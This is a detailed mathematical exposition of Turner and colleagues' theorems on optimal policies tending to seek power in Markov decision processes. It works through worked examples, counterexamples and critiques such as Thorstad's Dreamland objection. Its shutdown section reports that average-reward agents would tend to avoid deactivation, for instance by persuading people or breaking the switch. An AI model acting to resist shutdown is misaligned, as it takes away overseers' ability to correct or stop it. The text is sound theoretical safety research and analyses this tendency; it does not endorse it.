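If we move the entries of a visit distribution and the rewards in the same way, every number of visits still meets the same reward. So (φ·f)·(φ·r) = f·r for each vector f, and the best value in a set doesn't change either:

best(φ·X, φ·r) = best(X, r).

For example, if γ = ½ and S has reward 0, going left is worth half of R(C) plus half of R(O), and going right is worth half of R(H) plus half of the larger of R(A) and R(B).

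| Rewards | C | H | O | A | B | Value of f_O | Value of f_A | Value of f_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| φ·r | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The swap exchanges the values of f_O and f_A. The value of f_B changes from 2.5 to 4.5, because the swap would turn f_B into a visit to C followed by a permanent stay in B, and the agent can't take that route.

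Lemma E.17 extends this to reward distributions. Drawing a reward function from the relabelled distribution φ·D is the same as drawing one from D and then relabelling it, so the average of best(X, r) under D equals the average of best(φ·X, r) under φ·D. The equality still holds if we apply a function g to the best value before averaging. It also holds for quantities involving several sets, as long as we relabel all of them, which matters later for optimality probability.

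### A larger set has at least as large a maximum

The swap carries U into W, so φ·U is part of W. Adding vectors to a set can't lower its best value. Together with the relabelling identity, this gives

best(U, r) = best(φ·U, φ·r) ≤ best(W, φ·r).

The agent can earn at least as much by going right under φ·r as by going left under r. In the table, these values are 4.5 for right and 3.5 for left. Lemma E.21 extends this to distributions, where the average best value in U under D is at most the average best value in W under φ·D.

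The lemma also holds for any increasing function g of the best value. For example, if g is 1 when the best value reaches some target and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability that the agent can reach the target. With this g, the rest of the argument shows that, for most reward distributions, the larger set is at least as likely to contain an option that reaches the target.

Dominated members of U don't need a copy, because removing them never changes best(U, r). Suppose an agent can move freely between states X and Y, but can't return to X′ after moving from X′ to Y′. There are three visit distributions from X, but only two from X′, since the agent can't alternate between X′ and Y′. Alternating between X and Y is dominated, and the two non-dominated options from X, "stay" and "move, then stay", both have copies from X′. By Proposition 6.6, X′ therefore has at least as much POWER as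 X for most reward distributions, and the reverse comparison holds too. So preventing the agent from returning doesn't reduce its POWER in this sense, although most people would say that it removes an option.

### The swap reverses every preference for the smaller set

Suppose a reward function r makes left strictly better than right, so best(W, r) < best(U, r). We want to know which is better under the relabelled function φ·r, the "twin" of r. We already have best(U, r) ≤ best(W, φ·r). This inequality holds for every reward function, so we can also apply it to φ·r itself:

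best(U, φ·r) ≤ best(W, φ·φ·r) = best(W, r).

The equality holds because a swap undoes itself. Joining these facts gives

best(U, φ·r) ≤ best(W, r) < best(U, r) ≤ best(W, φ·r).

Under φ·r, then, right is strictly better than left. In the table the four numbers are 2, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5.

Lemma E.24 applies the same argument to averages instead of single values. If U has a higher average best value than W under a reward distribution D, then W has a higher average best value than U under φ·D. For example, let D give O a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and give every other state 0. At γ = ½, the average best value is ¼ on the left and 0 on the right. The relabelled distribution gives the random reward to A instead, so the averages become 0 on the left and ¼ on the right.

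The argument fails unless the relabelling undoes itself when applied twice. Take three states and the vectors u = (0, 1, 3) and w = (3, 0, 1). Moving every entry one place to the right, with the last entry going to the front, turns u into w, but doing this twice doesn't restore the original order. Suppose one state has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0. If the reward is in the first state, w is better, but if it is in the second or third, u is better. So u is ahead by two to one, even though a relabelling carries {u} into {w}. The argument breaks when the reward is in the second state, because relabelling moves it to the third, where u is also better.

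If a reward function favours U, moving its labels forwards gives a reward function for which the best value in W is high, and moving them backwards gives one for which the best value in U is low. When the relabelling is a swap, these are the same reward function, so W is better than U under it. Otherwise they are two different reward functions, and neither fact alone shows that W is better.

This problem doesn't arise when rewards are independent and identically distributed, because relabelling leaves such a distribution unchanged. Lemma E.21 is then enough by itself, which is why the early version of the paper could allow any permutation.

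### Pairing off the members of an orbit

The swap turns every reward function that favours left into one in the same orbit that favours right. It can't turn two different reward functions into the same one, because applying it again would have to give back both. So each orbit has at least as many members that favour right as favour left, which is the definition of "most". Lemma E.16 is the version of this argument for distributions.

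The orbit of "reward 1 at O" has six members, one for each state that could have the reward.

| State with reward 1 | Better at S | State with reward 1 in the twin | Better at S for the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | left | H | right |
| O | left | A | right |
| B | right | B | right |
| S | tie | S | tie |

The pairs C–H and O–A account for four members of the orbit, two favouring each side. The swap leaves B and S alone, so the reward functions with their reward at those states are their own twins. The one at B favours right and the one at S gives a tie, so right leads by 3 to 2. Turner and colleagues compare such a count to a vote in which each member of the orbit has one ballot, and the side with more options can't lose.

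Right leads because it has an extra room, B, with no counterpart on the left. In the larger orbit of the rewards 0 to 5, 396 assignments favour right and 212 favour left. The twins of those 212 all favour right. The other 184 assignments that favour right have twins that also favour right or give a tie.

The example has another suitable swap, which exchanges C with H and O with B. The two swaps don't guarantee a lead of two to one in this orbit, because both turn the reward function with its reward at C into the one with its reward at H. Turner and Tadepalli prove that n relabellings give a lead of at least n to one, but only if the relabelled versions of the members on the losing side are all different.

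"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" also shows that the pairing argument doesn't depend on Markov decision processes. It applies to any decision rule with an adjustable parameter, provided that one permutation of the parameter reverses the decision whenever the rule favors the smaller set. The paper calls such a rule "simply-retargetable". In one of its examples, the rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses the first of two options only when the number is 1. Exchanging 1 with 2 makes the rule choose the second option instead.

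The argument compares reward distributions only within an orbit. The blog post *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power* objects that "most distributions" should refer to the whole space, under some broad prior.

### From the four steps to POWER

POWER is an average of optimal values, so the four steps almost prove Proposition 6.6. The remaining difference is that POWER leaves out the agent's initial visit to the state and multiplies the result by (1 − γ)/γ.

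Turner and colleagues use the fact that the copy must hold at every discount rate, including 0. At γ = 0, a visit distribution contains only one visit to the starting state, so a swap that carries F(s′) into F(s) must carry s′ to s. Subtracting the initial visit from each side therefore preserves the match, as does multiplying every vector by the same positive number. At γ = 0 and γ = 1, POWER is a limit. The rescaled vectors converge at both ends, and the swap only reorders their entries, so the copy also holds in the limit.

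In the six-state example, the proposition applies to C and H. From C, the agent has one visit distribution, in which it visits C and then stays in O forever. The swap turns this into a distribution in which the agent visits H and then stays in A forever. H therefore has at least as much POWER as C for most reward distributions, at every discount rate.

An example from the paper's case study shows why the copy may use all the members of F(s), including dominated ones. In one pair of states, P and Q, the agent can stay in P or move to Q, but it must return from Q to P immediately. Starting from P, it can stay or alternate, and both options are non-dominated. In the other pair, X and Y, the agent can stay in either state. Starting from X, it can stay, alternate, or move to Y and stay there. Exchanging P with X and Q with Y carries both options from P into the set for X. Alternating is dominated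 from X, but the argument still holds because it requires only that the larger set contain the copy.

If P and Q have reward 1 and all other states have reward 0, the optimal value is 1/(1 − γ) from P and 0 from X. Exchanging the labels swaps these values. For most reward distributions, X has at least as much POWER as P. For independent uniform rewards at γ = ½, POWER is 2/3 at X and 11/18 (about 0.611) at P.

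Turner and colleagues warn that such comparisons hold only between pairs of states. In their case study, P has at least as much POWER as a terminal state for most reward distributions, and X has at least as much as P for most. The distributions in an orbit that satisfy the first comparison may not all satisfy the second, so it doesn't follow that most reward distributions rank all three states in this order.

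### From states to actions

By Proposition 6.9, an action with a larger set of visit distributions tends to seek more POWER. An action can lead to several next states by chance, so the proof compares averages of POWER over those states. One policy can be best from every state at once, so the average of the best values from the possible next states equals the best average that a single policy can achieve. The comparison is then again between best values in sets.

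This conclusion depends on the agent being unable to return to s after taking a′. The set for a′ contains only policies that take a′ every time they are in s, but POWER at the next state also takes into account policies that return to s and choose something else. If returning is possible, the set may therefore leave out some of the agent's options after a′, and a copy of it would not be enough to prove the conclusion. In the six-state example, the agent can never return to S, so going right seeks at least as much POWER as going left for most reward distributions.

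### Optimality probability and the agent's other options

Proposition 6.9 also covers how often an action is optimal. An action is optimal only if it does at least as well as everything else the agent could do, so we have to compare U and W with the full list of visit distributions, F(S), rather than look only at the best value in one set. Relabelling the rewards leaves the comparison unchanged only if we relabel F(S) too, and the relabelled list may contain vectors that no policy produces.

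In the six-state example, the full list is f_O, f_A and f_B. The swap exchanges f_O and f_A but turns f_B into something the agent can't do, so the proof temporarily removes f_B from the list.

Suppose left is optimal under r. Then f_O is at least as good as f_A and f_B, so it is still the best when we cross off f_B. The swap exchanges the two remaining vectors, so f_A is the better of the two under φ·r. When we put f_B back, the best vector is f_A or f_B, and the agent reaches either one by going right. So right is optimal under φ·r.

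Lemma E.27 uses this to show that the probability that left is optimal under D is at most the probability that right is optimal under φ·D. Lemma E.28 then repeats the reversal argument with optimality probabilities in place of average best values, and the pairing argument establishes the "most" claim as before.

For this to work in general, the swap must map the shortened list to itself. That list contains everything the agent can do except the members of the larger set that aren't copies of anything. The proof may also leave out some dominated vectors, since they never change the best value. The condition holds automatically when S has only two actions, but a third or fourth action can break it.

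Suppose S has two more actions, which lead to new corridors D and E, and the agent can go from either corridor to A or B. The set for right still contains a copy of the set for left. But whenever A or B is the best place to end up, the agent can get there through three corridors, and it chooses the one with the highest reward. If the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, then as γ approaches 1, the probability that left is optimal approaches 1/3, the chance that O has the highest reward of the three final states. The remaining 2/3 is split equally among the three corridors, so the probability that right is optimal approaches only 2/9.

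The swap fails here because exchanging the labels of O and A turns the route through D to A into a route through D to O, which doesn't exist. If D and E led to rooms of their own, the swap would leave those routes unchanged, and going right would again be at least as likely to be optimal as going left.

This is why Proposition 6.9 requires that the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of those actions, or an equivalent one, at s. Every other option then avoids these states. The original swap might still exchange labels elsewhere, so the proof replaces it with one that acts the same way on the states beyond the two actions and leaves all other labels unchanged. The new swap still maps the smaller set into the larger one, and it doesn't affect the agent's other options.

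The extra corridors don't change the POWER comparison, because POWER at C and at H depends only on what the agent can do from those states. H still tends to have more. So when the extra corridors are present, rewards are independent and γ is close to 1, going right seeks more POWER than going left but is less likely to be optimal.

Lemma E.49 covers choices the agent makes after its starting state. Suppose the agent starts in a lobby from which it can walk to S or leave through another door. The lemma compares the policies that go right at S with those that go left, by how often each group contains a policy that is optimal from the lobby. The condition is the same, with the states beyond S reachable only through S.

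### What goes wrong without a copy

In the five-state variant, left leads directly from S to O, while right leads through H to A or B. At γ = ½, the discounted visits are as follows.

| Route | S | H | O | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then left | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Right, then right | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

Relabelling can't turn two entries of 1 into one entry of 1 and two of ½, so there is no copy. The conclusion fails, even though the right side still offers two final rooms and the left side only one.

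Left is better than right when R(O) is greater than the average of R(H) and max(R(A), R(B)). We can assign the rewards −2, 0, 0.9, 0.96 and 1 to the five states in 5! = 120 ways. Left is better in 70 of these assignments and right in 50, with no ties.

| State with reward −2 | Left better | Right better |
|---|---|---|
| S | 14 | 10 |
| H | 24 | 0 |
| O | 0 | 24 |
| A | 16 | 8 |
| B | 16 | 8 |
| Total | 70 | 50 |

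If H has the −2, the average on the right is at most −0.5 and R(O) is at least 0, so left is always better. If O has the −2, right is always better, and these two rows cancel out.

If A has the −2, the agent never chooses A, so it compares R(O) with the average of R(H) and R(B). The four rewards left over are 0, 0.9, 0.96 and 1. Right is better in all six cases where O has the 0. If O has 0.9, right is better only when H and B have 0.96 and 1, which happens in two cases. If O has 0.96 or 1, left is always better, because the average of R(H) and R(B) is at most 0.95. Right is therefore better in 8 cases and left in 16. The counts are the same if B has the −2.

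If S has the −2, the −2 doesn't affect the choice, because every route visits S once. The agent then has a real choice between A and B, which helps the right side a little. Right is better in the six cases where O has the 0, and in four cases where O has 0.9 and H has 0.96 or 1.

The result depends on three of the rewards being close to 1 and the other two being much lower. A single reward is usually close to 1, but one low reward is enough to lower an average of two. The left route collects only one reward after S, while the right route has to pass through H first, and having a choice of final state doesn't make up for a low reward at H. In the six-state example, the left route also has to pass through a state, C, before its final state. If we put C back and add a sixth reward of any size, Proposition 6.9 guarantees that right is better in at least as many assignments as left.

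The proof fails at the reversal argument. Suppose the rewards are −2 for S, 0.9 for H, 0.96 for O, 1 for A and 0 for B. Without the reward of S, left is worth 0.96 and right is worth 0.95. If we exchange the rewards of O and A, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0.93, so left is still better. No other relabelling could repair the argument, because a single permutation that turned every assignment favouring left into one favouring right would require at least 70 assignments favouring right, and there are only 50.

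Other reward functions still favour right in the five-state variant. If one state has reward 1 and the others 0, right is better in three cases and left in one. For independent uniform rewards at γ = ½, right is optimal with probability 7/12, the exact reverse of the 70-to-50 split in favour of left. But the claim that "most" reward functions favour right requires the inequality to hold in every orbit, so a single exception refutes it.

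The POWER comparison still holds even here. Turner and colleagues prove Proposition 6.6 from a more general lemma, E.46, which also lets us look for a copy after removing the initial visits. After that removal, the left route is a permanent stay in O, and the routes from H are permanent stays in A or B. Exchanging O with A gives a copy, so H tends to have more POWER than O. Among the 120 assignments in the orbit of the five rewards, POWER is higher at H in 80 and at O in 40, although going left is better in 70.

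### When the tendency is strict

By itself, "most" allows an even split in every orbit, so two options that are mirror images of each other satisfy the definition in both directions. To rule out the converse, Turner and colleagues require in Proposition 6.9 that the larger set contain a visit distribution that is non-dominated among all the agent's options and isn't a copy of anything in the smaller set.

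In the six-state example this extra member is f_B. Suppose the rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution over a bounded range. The orbit of the resulting reward distribution has only one member. Under these rewards f_B is strictly best with positive probability, so right is strictly more likely to be optimal than left. For uniform rewards at γ = ½ the probabilities are 37/60 and 23/60. The converse is false because it would require at least as many members to favor left as right in every orbit, and the only member of this orbit favors right.

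An extra visit distribution on the right wouldn't make more reward functions favour right if it were dominated. Suppose C leads to O or a new state N, and H leads to A or B. H also has a third action that leads to A or B with equal probability. The right side then has three visit distributions and the left has two. But the third action's value is the average of the other two on the right, so it never raises the best value there. Swapping the labels of the two sides turns every reward function that favours left into one that favours right, and vice versa, so the split is even in every orbit.

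A strict tendency also doesn't mean that right is optimal more often than left in every orbit. In the original six-state example, suppose the rewards are 0 to 5 and γ is 0.1. After rescaling, left is worth 0.9 R(C) + 0.1 R(O), and right is worth 0.9 R(H) plus 0.1 times the reward of the better room. The rewards of C and H differ by at least 1, which makes a difference of at least 0.9, while the final rooms can make a difference of at most 0.5. The agent therefore goes to whichever of C and H has the higher reward, and the 720 assignments split evenly. At γ = ½, the same orbit favored right by 396 to 212, because the extra room matters more to a more patient agent.

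The strict version requires a discount rate γ strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, independent continuous rewards make left and right equally likely to be optimal, so they no longer refute the converse. The orbit of "reward 1 at O" still refutes it in this example, because Turner and colleagues define optimal policies at γ = 0 as the limit as γ approaches 0. Later rewards therefore break the tie when C and H have equal rewards, and the count is again 3 to 2.

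## What changes when the agent cares only about the long run?

For a copy to work at every discount rate, the swap must match the agent's positions on one side with those on the other at every step. This is because a visit distribution adds up γᵗ times the agent's position probabilities at each step t, and two such sums agree at every γ only if they agree term by term. The six-state example meets this condition because C delays the agent on the left for exactly as long as H delays it on the right. Adding a second corridor after C would break the match, as would removing C.

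An agent that cares only about the long run doesn't care how long it takes to get where it ends up. Turner and colleagues compare only the places where such an agent can end up, so the two branches no longer need to match in timing.

### Recurrent state distributions

A recurrent state distribution is the limit of (1 − γ)f as γ goes to 1. It gives the long-run share of time that the agent spends in each state. For the left route in the six-state example, with the states in the order S, C, H, O, A, B,

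(1 − γ)f_O = (1 − γ, γ(1 − γ), 0, γ², 0, 0) → (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

In the long run, an agent that goes to O spends all its time there, and the share of time it spends in S and C falls to zero. On the other two routes, it spends all its time in A or all its time in B. The five-state variant has the same three long-run distributions from S, because they don't depend on the route taken to the final state.

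The limit of (1 − γ)f as γ approaches 1 always exists. Each entry is a ratio of polynomials in γ and stays between 0 and 1, so it can't grow without bound or oscillate. The entries sum to 1 for every γ, so they also sum to 1 in the limit.

Some recurrent state distributions cover several states. An agent that alternates between X and Y has entries 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ), which both tend to ½ as γ tends to 1. An agent that tosses a coin once and then stays forever in A or B also has ½ for each, although it never moves between them.

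The average reward of a policy from a state is d·r, where d is the policy's recurrent state distribution from that state. As before, d is non-dominated if it is the single best choice for some reward function. If the agent can reach a state with certainty and stay there, the distribution for staying there is non-dominated. When that state has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0, staying earns 1 on average, and any other recurrent state distribution earns less because it includes time spent elsewhere.

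### POWER at γ = 1

The contribution of the agent's first visit to its starting state also vanishes in the limit, so POWER at γ = 1 is the average, over reward functions, of the largest d·r the agent can achieve from that state.

Turner and colleagues use this in Proposition 6.12, which shows that if the recurrent state distributions from s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones from s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ at γ = 1 for most reward distributions. The proof applies the earlier argument for average best values to recurrent state distributions.

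In the six-state example, S gives access to O, A and B, while H gives access only to A and B. Every long-run option from H is also available from S, so no relabelling is needed, and S has at least as much POWER as H at γ = 1 under every reward distribution. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 3/4 at S and 2/3 at H. At γ = ½, POWER at S was 79/120, below 2/3, because S is one step further from the choice between the rooms.

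An agent that cares only about the long run also loses no POWER by making a move it can undo. If the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, then the states' POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ) (Proposition 5.5), so it is equal at γ = 1.

### Theorem 6.13 and its proof

A policy is average-optimal if it earns the highest possible average reward from every state. Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of recurrent state distributions, U and W, that are available from the same state s. It has two conditions:

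- W contains a copy of U.
- No member of U or W shares a state with any non-dominated recurrent state distribution outside both sets.

The conclusion is that, for most reward distributions, W is at least as likely as U to contain an average-optimal choice.

Let φ be the swap, φ·U the copy of U inside W, and N the set of non-dominated distributions outside U and W. We restrict φ to the states that distributions in U or φ·U visit, fixing all other states. This is still a swap, because φ exchanges the states of U with those of φ·U. By the second condition, the distributions in N visit none of these states, so the restricted swap doesn't change them.

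Now suppose that U contains an average-optimal choice under a reward function r. Then

best(U, r) ≥ best(U ∪ φ·U ∪ N, r).

Relabel the vectors and the rewards together. The swap exchanges U with φ·U and fixes N, so

best(φ·U, φ·r) ≥ best(U ∪ φ·U ∪ N, φ·r).

Adding the remaining members of W to both sides preserves the inequality:

best(W, φ·r) ≥ best(U ∪ W ∪ N, φ·r).

The right side covers every non-dominated option, so it equals the highest average reward available from s. W therefore contains an average-optimal choice under φ·r. So the probability that U contains an average-optimal choice under a reward distribution is at most the probability that W contains one under the relabelled distribution. The pairing argument then completes the proof.

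The published proof restricts φ to the states that U or W visits. The result may not be a permutation if φ moves a state visited by an extra member of W to one that neither U nor W visits. Restricting φ to the states that U and its copy visit avoids the problem.

### Why the sets must not share states with other options

Suppose an agent can stay in O, stay in P, or alternate between P and Q, but can't stay in Q. Swapping O and P maps "stay in O" to "stay in P", so the first condition holds with one option in each set. The second condition fails because alternating is non-dominated and also visits P.

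For independent uniform rewards, the probabilities of being best are:

| Long-run option | Probability of being best |
|---|---|
| Stay in O | 5/12 |
| Stay in P | 4/12 |
| Alternate between P and Q | 3/12 |

Staying in P loses to alternating whenever Q has a higher reward than P. Staying in O has no closely related option that beats it in this way, so it is more likely to be best than staying in P, despite the copy. If W includes both options that visit P, every option is in one of the two sets and the theorem applies. W then contains the best option with probability 7/12.

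Turner and colleagues suggest applying the theorem to a robot in three similar rooms, with one group of recurrent state distributions per room. The theorem applies directly if the robot can't go back and forth between rooms. If it can, a circuit through two rooms belongs to neither room's group but shares states with both. One can still compare staying in the first room with everything else, because every distribution then falls into one of the two groups.

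### Ending up in any one state

Corollary 6.14 uses the same technique. Suppose that from s the agent can reach either of two different states, x or x′, with certainty and stay there forever. Then for most reward distributions, ending up somewhere other than x is at least as likely to be average-optimal as ending up in x. To prove this, let U contain only the distribution for staying in x, let W contain every other recurrent state distribution from s, and swap x with x′. Every recurrent state distribution from s is in U or W, so the second condition holds automatically.

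If there is a third such state, the converse is false. When rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, x is best only if its reward exceeds both of the others, which happens with probability at most 1/3. This reward distribution is the only member of its orbit, and it favours W.

The second half of Theorem 6.13 similarly states that the converse fails whenever W has a non-dominated member outside the copy of U. This can be false in stochastic environments. Suppose that one action leads to room X with probability ¾ and to room Y with probability ¼, a second action reverses these probabilities, and a third always leads to Y. Let U contain the first option and W the other two. The third option is non-dominated and outside the copy, but it is best only when Y has the higher reward, and then the second option is already better than the first. The third option therefore adds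 no reward functions for which W is better than U, and every orbit splits evenly. The corollary isn't affected, because x can have a higher reward than x′ even when the third state is best.

### The five-state variant again

In the five-state variant, let U contain "stay in O" and let W contain "stay in A" and "stay in B". An agent that maximises average reward goes to whichever of the three states has the highest reward. Of the 120 ways to assign the rewards −2, 0, 0.9, 0.96 and 1, O has the highest reward of the three in 40, and A or B does in 80. The agent therefore goes right under 80 assignments and left under 40, whereas at γ = ½ it went left under 70 and right under 50. The reward of H, which decided many of the cases at γ = ½, no longer matters.

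The agent doesn't have to be infinitely patient for this result. If we drop the reward of S and rescale the values, left is worth R(O) and right is worth (1 − γ)R(H) + γM, where M is the larger of R(A) and R(B). As γ rises, the last reward assignments to switch from favoring left to favoring right have −2 at H, 0.96 at O and 1 in one of the rooms. For these, right is worth 3γ − 2, which exceeds 0.96 once γ is above 74/75. Above that threshold, 80 assignments favor right and 40 favor left.

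However, no discount rate below 1 is high enough for every orbit. At γ = 0.9, 70 of the 120 permutations of the rewards −10, 0, 0.95, 0.997 and 1 again favor left, and 50 favor right. One can construct such rewards for any γ strictly between 0 and 1 by making the lowest very low and the top three very close together.

### Average-optimal policies and the limit of optimal policies

There are two ways to define optimal policies at γ = 1, and they can give different results. One is to maximise average reward. The other, which Turner and colleagues use, is to take the limit of the set of optimal policies as γ approaches 1 from below.

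If H has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0 in the six-state example, going right at S is worth γ and going left is worth 0. Going right is therefore best for every γ between 0 and 1, and also in the limit as γ approaches 1. However, the agent visits H at most once, so its average reward is 0 under every policy. All 64 policies are average-optimal, but only the 32 that go right at S are optimal in the limit.

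A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite process has such a policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) notes that Blackwell-optimal policies are always average-optimal, but the example shows that the reverse is not always true. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) explains that the two differ because Blackwell-optimal policies also account for transient costs, which the agent incurs before it reaches its long-run behaviour.

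Near γ = 1, the value of a policy is approximately g/(1 − γ) + h, where g is the average reward per step and h is the total gain or loss relative to that average. Average optimality compares policies only by g. A stricter criterion breaks ties in g by comparing h, and still stricter ones use the smaller terms that follow. For example, a policy that receives a single reward of 1 at step 1 has value γ, and one that receives it at step 2 has value γ². Both policies have g = 0 and h = 1, so the earlier reward ranks higher only when the next term is compared.

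*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes this hierarchy of criteria and calls the lower ones "underselective". It also warns against setting γ extremely close to 1 in practice, because with finite numerical precision the first terms then swamp the later ones, and the computed policy may be only average-optimal.

If rewards come from a continuous distribution, two different non-dominated recurrent state distributions tie with probability 0. The limiting and average-reward definitions of optimality then agree about where the agent ends up, but they can still disagree about its first action. In the six-state example with the extra corridors D and E, which also lead to A and B, left has probability 1/3 of being optimal in the limit and right has probability 2/9, as shown earlier. Under average reward, all three corridors are equally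 good, so right is optimal with probability 2/3. Theorem 6.13 concerns average-reward optimality.

### Why the limits exist

Because values are rational functions of γ, the optimal policies change only finitely often as γ rises. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the discount rates as divided into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal rule. Turner and colleagues bound the number of changes explicitly, citing a 1968 result by Steven Lippman that the ranking of two visit distributions by value can switch at most 2|S| + 1 times, where |S| is the number of states. Multiplying this limit by the number of pairs of visit distributions, summed over all starting states, gives an upper bound on the number of different sets of optimal policies.

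In the six-state example there are three pairs from S and one from H, so the bound is 4 × 13 = 52, but the true maximum is 3. The comparison between left and right depends on the sign of (1 − γ)(R(C) − R(H)) + γ(R(O) − M), which is linear in γ and so changes sign at most once. This leaves one optimal set before the change, one at the tie and one after it.

For each reward function, the optimal policies therefore stop changing once γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the reward function. If R(C) is 1 more than R(H), and R(O) is 0.01 less than M, the agent goes left until γ reaches 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Shrinking the 0.01 gap moves this switch as close to 1 as we like. To show that optimality probabilities also have limits, Turner and colleagues consider the probability that a randomly drawn reward function's optimal policies still change between γ and 1. This probability falls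 to 0 as γ approaches 1, and it bounds how far the optimality probability at γ can be from its limit.

POWER has the stronger property that it can't jump at γ = 1. Each entry of (1 − γ)f has a bounded slope for γ from 0 to 1, and there are finitely many policies, so one bound covers them all. Taking maxima and averages preserves this bound. If an action seeks strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 under some reward distribution, it therefore also does so for every γ close enough to 1. With uniform rewards, for instance, S must overtake H in POWER at some γ between ½ and 1. Turner and colleagues don't prove a similar link between average optimality and optimality at high γ, and leave it to future work.

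### When seeking POWER is a detour

In the earlier detour example, the action that leads to POWER 3/4 is less likely to be optimal than the one that leads to POWER 2/3.

These numbers come from a simple layout. Going north takes the agent to a lookout, where it can stay forever or walk on to a hall with two rooms. Going northeast takes it straight to the hall.

When one of the rooms is best, stopping at the lookout on the way means spending one step in a worse place instead of in that room. In the limit as γ goes to 1, going north is therefore optimal with probability 1/3 and going northeast with probability 2/3. Under average reward, a single step doesn't change the average, so going north is always average-optimal, while going northeast is average-optimal with probability only 2/3. The two definitions of optimality at γ = 1 therefore rank the actions in opposite orders.

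Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on the mean of the optimal value, while optimality probability is more like a comparison of medians. The lookout raises the mean because it is sometimes much better than either room, but it is best in only a third of cases.

The mismatch can't arise at a fork, where two actions lead to sets of recurrent state distributions that don't overlap. If the first set contains a copy of the second, and the agent can't reach the states in either set through its other options, the first action tends both to be average-optimal and to seek POWER. State S in the five-state variant is such a fork. Turner and colleagues expect forks to be reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

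### Shutdown

Corollary 6.14 is about where an agent stays, not which states it passes through. A robot that can idle anywhere in a room tends not to idle forever in the exact centre, but it may cross the centre many times. An agent can't leave a terminal state, though, so if it doesn't end up there, it never entered. Therefore, if the off state is terminal and agents could settle somewhere else, those that maximise average reward tend to avoid being switched off.

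This is the basis for Turner and colleagues' remark that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible". The qualification matters because an agent may be unable to prevent its deactivation. If it has a 1 per cent chance of being switched off at every step, whatever it does, it is certain to be off eventually. Its only recurrent state distribution is then "all time in O", so the corollary doesn't apply.

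When the agent does have a choice, the corollary doesn't specify how the agent stays on. It might walk past the switch, persuade someone not to press it, or break it. These routes have the same average reward if they lead to the same long-run behaviour, because what happens along the way doesn't affect the average.

In the abstract of his dissertation, Turner makes a broader claim than the corollary. He writes that most reward functions have "optimal policies which avoid deactivation" and doesn't mention average reward. In the five-state variant at γ = ½, with O as the off state, 70 of the 120 assignments have no optimal policy that avoids deactivation. The abstract of the paper by Turner and colleagues does restrict its claim about larger sets of terminal states to agents that maximise average reward.

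### Pac-Man

Corollary 6.14 is also the basis for the Pac-Man result described at the start, which is that agents maximising average reward tend not to go left into the ghost. Going left leads to a single "game over" state, and the agent can settle elsewhere by going another way.

Turner and colleagues model "game over" as a screen that shows the final configuration of the game, so dying in a different place, or with different pellets left, leads to a different terminal state with its own reward. Many of the options the player keeps by not going left may be later deaths. The corollary gives a reason to avoid this particular death now, but it doesn't show that the player tends to survive. Showing that would require comparing all the "game over" screens with all the ways of playing on forever.

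## What does the comparison depend on, and which later results relax it?

The Pac-Man result treats each "game over" screen as a separate terminal state, but a modeller could equally treat them all as one state. The theorems apply to both models and can give opposite answers, because the number of options on each side depends on how the model divides the world into states. The comparison also assumes that every member of an orbit has equal weight, that agents act optimally and see the full state, and that the copies are exact. Some later results drop one or more of these assumptions.

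### How finely to divide the states

Suppose we replace O in the six-state example with three terminal states, O₁, O₂ and O₃. The agent is off in all three, and they differ only in some detail, such as which light stays on. So that the agent can choose among them at C, we also add a third action, which has the same effect as right in every other state.

The left side now has three visit distributions and the right side has two. Swapping C with H, O₁ with A and O₂ with B maps the right-hand set into the left-hand set. By Proposition 6.9, going left is therefore at least as likely to be optimal as going right for most reward distributions, at every discount rate. With independent uniform rewards and γ = ½, the probability that left is optimal rises from 23/60 (about 0.38) to 59/105 (about 0.56). For an agent that maximises average reward, it rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

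If the state instead records the agent's first two actions, "left, then left" and "left, then right" end in two different off states. The two sides of the example are then symmetric, so every orbit splits evenly. The agent therefore tends to stay on if there is one off state, has no tendency if there are two, and tends to switch off if there are three, although the building is the same in all three cases.

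Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on this kind of change. He replaces the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' case study with "Dreamland", a large network of states representing harmless activities, such as counting sheep. The agent can move around in Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this conclusion, designers could remove the danger by giving agents a Dreamland. We could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states about equally, but then we would no longer be predicting behaviour by counting states, which the argument from the single shutdown state also relies on.

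A defender can answer that once designers settle what the agent observes and which actions it has, the environment determines the transitions, so the description isn't a free choice. If the agent's sensors can't distinguish the three off states, no reward function on its observations can assign them different rewards, and a model that separates them includes goals the agent couldn't have. This works against someone who splits states just to win the argument. It helps less with agents nobody has designed yet, because we would have to guess what they will observe. Even if the sensors can distinguish the lights, designers probably won't make the reward depend on them.

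Requiring the three off states to have equal rewards doesn't restore the original result. If each of them has reward 5 and the other five states have the rewards 0 to 4, the only rearrangements that keep the off states equal leave the 5s where they are. In all 120 of these, an agent that maximises average reward goes left. Merging the off states first does restore the result, because a relabelling can then exchange the reward for being off with the reward for being in A. The choice of states therefore also determines which rewards can be exchanged.

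### Equal weight for every rearrangement

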